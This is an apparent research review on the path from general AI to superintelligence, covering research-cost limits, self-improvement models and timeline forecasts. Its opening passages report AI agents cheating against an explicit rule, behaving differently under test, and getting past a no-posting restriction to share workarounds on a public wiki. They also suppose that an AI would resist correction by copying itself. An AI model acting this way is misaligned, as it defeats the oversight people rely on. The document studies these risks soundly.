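People disagree about the size of the difference. Those who think it is large point out that developers can see incompetence more easily than bad aims. A useless drug fails in trials, whatever the aims of the AI that designed it. A system with the wrong goals could still do excellent work, and if it recognized a test, it could behave well until the test was over. In the simulated conference, one agent guessed that the organizers had planted the open problems to test for cheating. They actually wanted to study collaboration, but the guess shows that current models already consider whether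 they are being tested.

A second reason is that some errors may be impossible to correct. The maker of an ordinary product can fix a fault after it fails, but an ASI with the wrong goal would have a reason to prevent the repair, since it would be less likely to achieve its current goal if developers gave it a new one. It might copy itself to other computers or persuade people to leave it running. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers can practice only on systems too weak to take control, and that their methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so.

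How much this matters depends on how suddenly systems become that capable and how much access people give them. If progress is gradual, developers will see many failures while they can still correct them. In one such failure, in June 2026, OpenAI's agents were allowed to read the internet but not post on it. Clark reports that they found a way to post on an obscure German wiki, where they left about 18,000 messages sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. Their activity fell sharply the day after OpenAI found out. People could correct this error, but only after the agents had exchanged messages on a public website.

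The main reply is that more capable systems can help with alignment. They are less likely to misunderstand an instruction, and they can look for flaws in other systems or run experiments like the one by Wen and colleagues. If each generation helps people check a slightly stronger one, people won't have to judge an ASI unaided.

A system can understand an instruction and still not follow it, as the conference agents did when they broke an explicit rule against cheating. Someone also has to judge whether AI-written alignment research is any good, which is often an open-ended task. The reply is strongest where a proposal leads to an experiment with a clear result, and weakest where people would have to rely on advice from systems whose aims they doubt.

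A company might be able to build an ASI without solving alignment. If skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that can't be checked, the company could produce a system that far surpasses people but doesn't do what they intend. Companies have commercial reasons to fix some alignment faults, since few customers would pay for faked results, but those reasons are weakest for faults that neither customers nor testers can detect.

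## Rising research costs and whether AI researchers can overcome them

Even with enough data and a good way to judge results, progress from AGI to ASI could stall because the research costs too much or takes too long. Optimists reply that AGI will do the research itself, and that companies will soon be able to run enormous numbers of AI researchers cheaply.

### Chips, power and money

Larger AI systems need more chips, more electricity and more capital. Chips are already close to some physical limits. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points out that the best circuits use transistors only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, that packing in more can make a circuit overheat, and that a new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. Buying more chips doesn't always help either. *From AGI to ASI* warns that as models grow, moving data between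 memory and processors, or between thousands of machines, can take more time than the calculations.

Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for a decade, but it is very unlikely to keep that pace for another. At that rate, a company that spends $10 billion this year would spend about $95 trillion ten years from now, most of what the world economy produces in a year. Local opposition can also block construction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that such opposition ended at least 20 data center projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

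Some research also has steps that must be done in order, which limits how much extra spending can speed it up. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could manage this in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them, test them, and repeat the process several times. Training an AI system likewise includes long chains of calculations, each of which has to wait for the one before. With more chips, a company can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or similar advances to finish any one of them sooner. If every experiment takes a month and builds on the last, even researchers who think a thousand times faster than people can complete only twelve rounds a year.

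### Ideas that get harder to find

Research tends to become less productive as a field matures. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish caught are near the surface and bite at anything, while the remaining ones are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s.

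The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found research effort rising and research productivity falling sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. Its leading example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

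AI researchers would face the same difficulty. They might learn a field faster than people and forget less of it, but, as Thorstad says, the easy discoveries run out because of the nature of the problem, no matter who is working on it.

### Running 18 times as many AI researchers

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind answer Bloom with an estimate of how fast effective compute is growing. Over the past decade, better hardware has given about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, spending has grown 2.5 times a year, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. Multiplied together:

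1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10 and call it a conservative estimate, though all three figures are uncertain. Chip companies took more than forty years to increase their number of human researchers eighteenfold, which is growth of about 7% a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. It might do so within hours by moving computers from other work.

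Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if spending stopped growing, the cost of a fixed AI workload would fall by three-quarters each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten.

Their reply leaves out several things, some of which they mention. The figure of 15 months includes extra spending on hardware. Without that spending, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year (1.5 × 3), and the eighteenfold increase takes nearly two years. More advanced AI researchers may also each need more computing power. The reply also covers only the thinking part of research. Eighteen times as many researchers may want 18 times as many experiments, which need chips, laboratories and time.

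Ideas get harder to find as discoveries accumulate, regardless of how much time passes. Over about forty years, chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers grew eighteenfold. If AI researchers achieved another 21 doublings in two years, they might face forty years' worth of rising difficulty in that time. Multiplying the workforce quickly is therefore not enough, because each discovery must also add more research capacity than the next one requires.

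### The arguments of Good and Chalmers

The idea that it would goes back to Good, who argued in 1965 roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind.

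The third step is reasonable. People built the first such machine, so a better designer should be able to improve on it. The fourth step needs more support, because the improvements could shrink. If the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the next 2.5% better, and so on, no machine will ever be more than 22% better than the first. Good's argument also begins with a machine that is already an ASI, so it doesn't cover getting from AGI to ASI.

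The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), filled in that step. In his terms, "AI" is a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is far more intelligent still. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.

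Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that no obstacle, such as a disaster or a decision to stop, gets in the way. A critic at a talk by Chalmers, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that he refused to define any of the three levels. The published paper is clearer about the last level, AI++, which it describes as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Most definitions of ASI don't require so large a gap.

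The second premise rests on the idea of an extendible method, one that people can improve to get more intelligent systems. *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives programming as an example, since all known software seems open to improvement. Human reproduction, by contrast, reliably makes human-level minds, but parents can't get a genius by doing it better. If developers build AGI by an extendible method, they should be able to go further. How much further depends on the method, and one that relies on copying human experts might not extend very far.

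Chalmers bases the third premise on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer could then design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and the improvements would not shrink as they did in the example above. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

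Thorstad objects that this evidence comes from a single moment, very early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad also objects to equating intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so extra intelligence doesn't reliably bring extra design ability. Both objections are fair, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little historical support.

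### Thorstad's wider case, and the replies

Thorstad also doubts that any process of this kind could keep accelerating for long. He gives the example of the human population, which grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 projected it would become infinite by 2026. Instead, growth slowed. Anyone who expects AI to keep accelerating through many rounds of improvement therefore needs an unusually good argument.

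One reason for doubt is that a single slow step can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of a job becomes instantaneous and the last tenth can't be improved, the whole job gets only ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect something similar in AI research. AI may be good at improving the parts of training that are easy to test, but those gains will fade as the other parts come to account for most of the cost. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

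The share of research tasks that only people can do could shrink, however. If AI learns to do nine-tenths of the remaining tenth, the maximum speedup rises from ten times to a hundred. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both increasing AI researchers' output per chip and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. Efficiency gains alone are soon limited by the tasks AI can't do, so the outcome depends heavily on how quickly that share falls.

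Thorstad's other main reason is that capability has grown much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains on the usual measures. Chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

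But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. On the Elo scale, every 400 points added to a player's lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in those odds. No one knows which scale is right for intelligence in general. The sounder conclusion is that large increases in computing power may produce modest increases in ability. Researchers should measure directly how much those increases in ability help with research.

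In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply to Thorstad partly by separating a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they argue is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are very improbable, but that self-improving AI could still make important gains in a short time.

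Thorstad's argument concerns a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person, but most definitions of ASI require less. A burst of improvement that ran out after a few years might be enough to get from AGI to ASI, even if it fell far short of Chalmers's AI++.

### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have turned the disagreement into a question about one number. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more with the next round. It has already begun in a small way. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%.

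In the simplest model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Software efficiency measures how much a company gets out of that hardware, so doubling efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research (all research done so far by anyone). If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative research quadruples efficiency.

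To double efficiency once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes that many times as much research as the last. But there are now twice as many researchers to do it. Dividing one by the other gives the change in the time each doubling takes:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is exactly 1, the growing workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty. Above 1, progress speeds up, and below 1 it slows down. Here are three cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months:

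| Value of *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 6 months | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16.2 months | 21.7 months | 29.3 months | 53 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. This can take less than five years or more than fifty, depending on modest differences in *r*. Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, so Bloom's finding alone doesn't show whether AI researchers can overcome that difficulty.

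When *r* is 1.5, the doubling times also add up to less than five years, however many doublings there are. In the model, software would therefore become infinitely efficient within five years. Economists call this a singularity. It can't really happen, because software must eventually approach the limit of what the hardware allows, and then *r* falls and the acceleration ends. The model is therefore more useful for the first few doublings than for the long run.

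The table also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done each month. Some of them will duplicate one another's work, which economists call stepping on toes. If doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%, the dividing line stays at *r* = 1, but the doubling times change more gradually. With *r* at 1.5, the first three doublings take 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months.

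### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* from history by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Computer chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, yet their *r* is about 5, far above 1, because density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times. Chip research didn't take off by itself because transistors couldn't do the research and every new generation of chips needed new factories.

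The estimates for AI software are lower and much less certain. Forethought concluded in 2025 that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts *r* above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated wide ranges that fall on both sides of 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and they thought the underlying data were poor. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews the most detailed study of returns to software research and concludes that accelerating growth is plausible but the evidence is inconclusive. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson give a 90% range of 0.82 to 2.42 for software that solves linear programs, a type of optimization problem.

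In a more recent estimate, from September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put the improvement in algorithms at threefold a year. They put the growth in research effort, which includes staff and computing power for experiments, at threefold a year too. That makes the ratio 1, exactly on the dividing line. But they also list an estimate that algorithms are improving tenfold a year, which would raise the ratio to about 2.1. This evidence is too uncertain to show which side of the line AI research is on.

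The simple model assumes that AI has fully taken over research. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the loop is today, while people still do much of the work. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling software efficiency raises the index score by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain would have to double research output, which means an increase of about 15% per point.

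The actual figure seems to be about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive, when the company's models had gained 16 points since its first coding agent. Growth of 9% per point compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research output by a little under 50%, but it would need to rise by 100%. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, but they also think the effect of each point is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

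Besides improving software, better AI can help to design chips and earn money to pay for more of them, and each of these feedback loops could speed up AI progress. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* gives a chance of about 50% that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These figures are based on judgment. The loops most likely to work are also slower, because they require building factories.

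Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the loops in one model. They find that progress in one area of research can make up for diminishing returns in another, and that higher output pays for more research in all of them. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, AI takes over all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes explosive within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The conclusion depends heavily on that condition, which assumes an answer to Thorstad's objection about the last slow step.

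### Whether experiments set the limit

All of these estimates depend on how much researchers can do without more computing power for experiments. AI companies' experiments already use a lot of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of released models, and most of the rest went into experiments. If a million new AI researchers have to share the same computers, most may spend their time waiting to run experiments.

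Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether researchers can make up for scarce computing power. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how each company's mix of staff and computing changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. From this they calculated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of computing by choosing experiments more carefully, but if it is below 1, additional research effort soon adds little without more computing.

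Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers could easily replace computing. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was about zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. In that case, they say, software could improve explosively only if it would have done so with a fixed number of human researchers, which they find implausible.

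The difference comes from the size of the AI models. Computing has become much cheaper, but the largest models have grown faster than computing costs have fallen, so a single full-scale experiment has become more expensive. More efficient software doesn't solve this, because companies use the gains to train better models, and experiments then have to match the scale of those models. AI researchers could help by learning to predict the results of large experiments from much smaller ones. But in the growth model, these predictions have to keep improving, because a one-time gain doesn't affect whether growth becomes explosive.

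We can't tell from the data which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training. That is close to assuming that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, which makes the result for such experiments especially uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could find out more directly by giving some teams more staff and others more computing, or more cheaply by asking research managers how much each would help.

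Separate evidence suggests that software and hardware have to advance together. Cunningham and colleagues report work by Gundlach and others showing that better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. If so, a company that found much better algorithms might not get their full benefit until it had built larger computers. The software loop would then run for a while and stall until factories had produced enough hardware.

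Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. AI needs to be good at research on algorithms to keep the loop going, but not at diplomacy or running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues think a rapid acceleration is more likely at first in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than across the whole economy. The loop would produce an ASI only if it led to something more widely useful, such as a method for learning new jobs from very few examples.

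### Whether many copies could make a superintelligence

A company might not need a single superhuman AI if enough human-level ones working together could do what no group of people can. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of AGIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would not amount to an ASI. They expect such a group to be easier to manage than a large human organization. An AGI chief executive could talk to every employee directly instead of through ten layers of managers.

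Whether adding more AI agents increases a group's ability depends on the work. In 2026, AI translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language into another in under two weeks. This kind of job suits a large group because different agents can work on different files and a computer can test whether the result still works. Developing a new theory in physics can't be divided up in the same way. If the quality of research ideas follows a bell curve, a hundred times as many researchers would find a better idea, but far less than a hundred times better, since the best of 100 ideas would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average and the best of 10,000 about 3.9.

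Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, since Bohr disagreed with Einstein. Readers of *Rebooting the singularity* had a similar argument with a co-author, who asked them to imagine a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented AI researcher. The copies start with no new ideas or training, but they can retrain. A company that hires ordinary engineers has to settle for less talented ones as it grows, whereas every copy of Ava is as talented as the original. A reader answered that a firm staffed only by Avas would be a "literal groupthink factory" with all of her blind spots.

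Both views are probably right, but for teams of different sizes. Ten Avas could work on ten problems and do nearly ten times as much, but a million would need a million useful things to do. Trammell thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because they can retrain a neural network far more freely than anyone can retrain a person. Today's AI teams are much less varied. *From AGI to ASI* says that their specialists are often the same general model with different instructions, and that the teams gain mostly from working in parallel.

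Evidence from 2026 on how groups of agents scale is still thin. Genewein and colleagues mention studies in which larger groups finish sooner but use more computing in total, with results that depend on how well the task divides and how the group is organized. Groups can also waste effort. At DeepMind's simulated mathematics conference, many agents kept working on problems that were already closed.

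Trammell points out that most models of self-improvement leave out this difficulty. They assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. In practice, a company needs ways to divide the work, share what each agent learns and combine the results. If those methods improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual models hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may come later, or progress may speed up once and then stay at that speed. AI should bring a large initial gain, because new copies need no training. Researchers have hardly studied how quickly coordination will improve after that. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to find the size at which extra agents stop helping.

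The ability of the copies matters as well as their number. Even a very large number of copies of a median mind may lack the talent for the hardest problems. Copies of a system that matches the best expert in every field would have all of humanity's talent, and would never tire or quit. A million of them would have a good chance of beating 30,000 human experts at most tasks, even if they duplicated a lot of work. Their advantage would be smallest on problems where everyone has to wait for the same experiment.

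## Forecasts of the gap between general AI and superintelligence

Forecasting how long the step from AGI to ASI will take requires estimating how much research it needs and how fast AI will do that research. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the two separately in their April 2025 takeoff forecast, so it is still a useful example even though they have since replaced it.

The first milestone is a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best engineer, but much faster and in many copies. The next is a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best people at choosing and interpreting experiments. After that comes a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than anyone at AI research but not necessarily at anything else, and then ASI. AGI is not one of these milestones and might arrive at almost any point along the way.

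### How 95 years of research could take two months

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated the human-only research time, the number of years that human researchers would need without AI help. They assumed that the company couldn't hire more researchers or use more hardware. They then estimated how many times faster the research would go with the help of the AI available at the start and end of the step. These are their median estimates:

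| Step | Human-only research time | Speedup from AI | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (with a 15% chance of none) | 5 to 25 times | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months |

At a constant speedup of 250, the 95 years of research in the last step would take about four and a half months. At 2,000, they would take 17 days. If the speedup grows exponentially from 250 to 2,000 as the work gets done, which is an eightfold increase, the answer is in between:

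calendar time = (95 ÷ ln 8) × (1/250 − 1/2,000) ≈ 0.16 years, or 58 days

The last step, to ASI, therefore contains about 80% of the research but takes only about a fifth of the calendar time. By this forecast, ASI adds by far the most difficulty of any milestone and has the shortest wait. The wait is short only if the speedup keeps growing. If the speedup stopped at 25-fold, the last step would take almost four years.

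Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027. On that assumption, their median forecast for ASI was April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100.

### Where the 95 years came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that it would take a total of ten years of human research to build an AI as good as the median researcher at a leading company, and five more to match the company's best researcher. Going from median to best therefore multiplies the total research by 1.5. They define the superintelligent researcher as being ahead of the best person by twice the gap between median and best on a logarithmic scale, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to about 34, an increase of about 19 years.

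They guessed that the step to ASI would be one and a half times as large as that jump. By the same reasoning, the total would rise from 34 years to 114, adding 80 years of work. Their simulation, which also allows for uncertainty in the guesses, gave a median of 95.

The size of that last jump is the sum of two parts. Going from far above one company's researchers to far above everyone in the field takes a bit less than one jump. Extending that lead to every other mental task takes only another half a jump, because they expected much of what makes an AI good at research to carry over. They then raised the total from 1.25 to 1.5 jumps.

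The half jump is the weakest part of the forecast. It has to cover law, medicine, diplomacy and management, including all the fields where good data are scarce and results take years to appear. Kokotajlo and Lifland had no measurements to support it. If they are wrong about how well research skill transfers, the forecast may be reasonable for superhuman AI research but poor for ASI.

The result also depends heavily on the early guesses. If matching the best researcher took ten extra years instead of five, the middle step would need 60 years of human research and the last one about 560. At the same speedups, those 560 years would still take only 11 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 to a million years of human research, though they think the upper end is probably too high.

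### How much rests on judgment

Kokotajlo and Lifland based their speedup estimates partly on a survey of friends, eight current and former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Choosing better experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25, and squaring this gives roughly the tenfold increase from 25 to 250. For the final increase to 2,000, they calculated a larger number and lowered it by judgment because they expected diminishing returns.

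The speedup of 25 was estimated in three ways. The first multiplied together the gains from better debugging, smaller experiments and other improvements, and gave 417, which was rejected as too high. The other two gave 26 and 24, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both used the same rough adjustment for researcher quality.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch how long the first two steps would take. Four of them estimated about 0.55 years for the first, and three estimated one year for the second. The estimate in the main forecast was 0.3 years for each. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which they considered unavoidable with so little evidence.

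Other researchers disputed the order of events. Erdil and Barnett argued that AI research needs such a broad range of abilities that AI might automate it after most other work. They also expected a shortage of data and computing power for experiments to end any burst of software progress before efficiency had risen tenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that AI companies have a strong incentive to automate their own research first and plenty of data to do it with, and that AI was already automating coding faster than most jobs. Events since then support Kokotajlo and Lifland on coding, but don't show whether AI that is excellent at research will soon be excellent at everything else.

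### The forecast since 2025

Kokotajlo and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, and the scenario was never a confident prediction of 2027.

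In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with a larger model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model allows for hardware growth and adds the milestone of top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Such an AI is the all-round expert from the earlier example and a strict version of AGI.

The new model's median path to ASI is slower. In the old forecast, each doubling of the speedup from AI took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each takes 20% longer than the last if only "research taste" improves, meaning the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The group lowered its estimate of how quickly AI acquires this skill after looking at how fast AI had moved through the human range on other measures. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling still takes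 less time than the last.

Lifland then adjusted the results, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. He gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow an automated coder within one year and a 60% chance that it would within three.

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about how fast research taste improves, which affects the forecast time from automated coder to ASI. With Kokotajlo's settings, the AI Futures Project put that time at one year. Changing only the research taste estimate to Lifland's raised it to 1.75 years.

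METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the model's complexity. The model has 33 parameters, compared with eight in METR's alternative. One of the 33 controls whether AI's progress toward longer coding tasks speeds up by itself, and changing it can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

The August 2026 revision partly addresses this criticism. AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for each method, and they admit that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views. The revision also accounted for the time it takes to train a model with new software, which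 lowered the forecast probability of very fast progress to ASI.

Forecasts of top-expert AI have moved back and forth. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, while Lifland's went from 2031 to 2035. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their dates for automated coding earlier because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. By August, Kokotajlo's median for top-expert AI was November 2028, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog.

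Press coverage made some of these changes look larger than they were. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January that the new forecast put superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project complained that such articles had treated results based on Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view and compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median falls after the most likely year, so this comparison shows a delay even if the forecast has not changed.

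In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in their AI 2027 scenario. If that pace continued, the period from automated coding to ASI, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August they put the pace at 70–90%.

In November, the group decided that events might be ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

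This is consistent with the August figure, because the earlier comparison covered many measures and the new one covers only how much AI is accelerating research. The new comparison also depends on one uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors. Later that month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligence itself might arrive as soon as the following year. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would make that possible, but according to the 2025 estimates, the two largest steps would remain.

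### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Most surveys cover when AGI will arrive but not what happens next. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about both in a survey published in 2014, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Their 170 respondents came from two conferences, a Greek AI association and a list of the most cited AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 machines could work in most professions at least as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom then asked how soon after that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within 30.

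The typical respondent therefore expected the gap to last years or decades. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast a much shorter gap of about a year, even though their stricter definition of ASI requires a large lead at every mental task, not just in most professions. But the respondents answered long before AI could do any AI research, and few of them had probably thought through how much it might help with that research.

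Small changes in a question's wording can change forecasts by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. AI Futures Project reports that the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for being able to automate every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better than people should also be able to do every job. The 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had not settled on a view. The first wording is also close to some definitions of ASI, so anyone who treats 2047 as a date for AGI is already including much of the progress from AGI to ASI.

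The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI more exactly, as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Between April and May 2026, the institute asked panelists when a majority of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with very good records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047.

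This standard is higher than matching a typical worker, and meeting it requires agreement among the panelists as well as a working system. Both requirements push the date later. They would also shorten the remaining step to ASI, but the institute didn't ask about that step.

Subtracting one group's AGI date from another group's ASI date doesn't give a reliable estimate of the gap. In early September 2026, the median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was February 2033, according to a reader of the AI Futures Project blog. Forecasters at Sentinel, a group that monitors large-scale risks, gave a median of 2039 for an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Subtracting the Metaculus date from Sentinel's gives a gap of about six years, but subtracting the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI date of 2050 would mean that ASI arrives eleven years before AGI. The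 groups have different members and definitions, and Sentinel's forecast assumes no slowdown or catastrophe. To learn about the gap, researchers have to ask the same people about both milestones, as Müller and Bostrom did.

Recent experience suggests that the later forecasts for AGI are too late. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. A question in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey shows the same problem. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

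That record of underestimating progress is a good reason to expect AGI sooner. It is weaker evidence about the gap between AGI and ASI, because nobody has yet seen a system go from one to the other. A group that underestimates progress toward human level could also still be right that the fields with slow feedback will take decades.

### Deliberate slowdowns

Governments and companies could also deliberately lengthen the gap. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has stated that its forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, its forecasters had not agreed on whether to allow for government intervention. On this assumption, a median of 2028 means a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by then if nobody deliberately slows progress. Anyone who thinks a slowdown is likely would forecast a later date.

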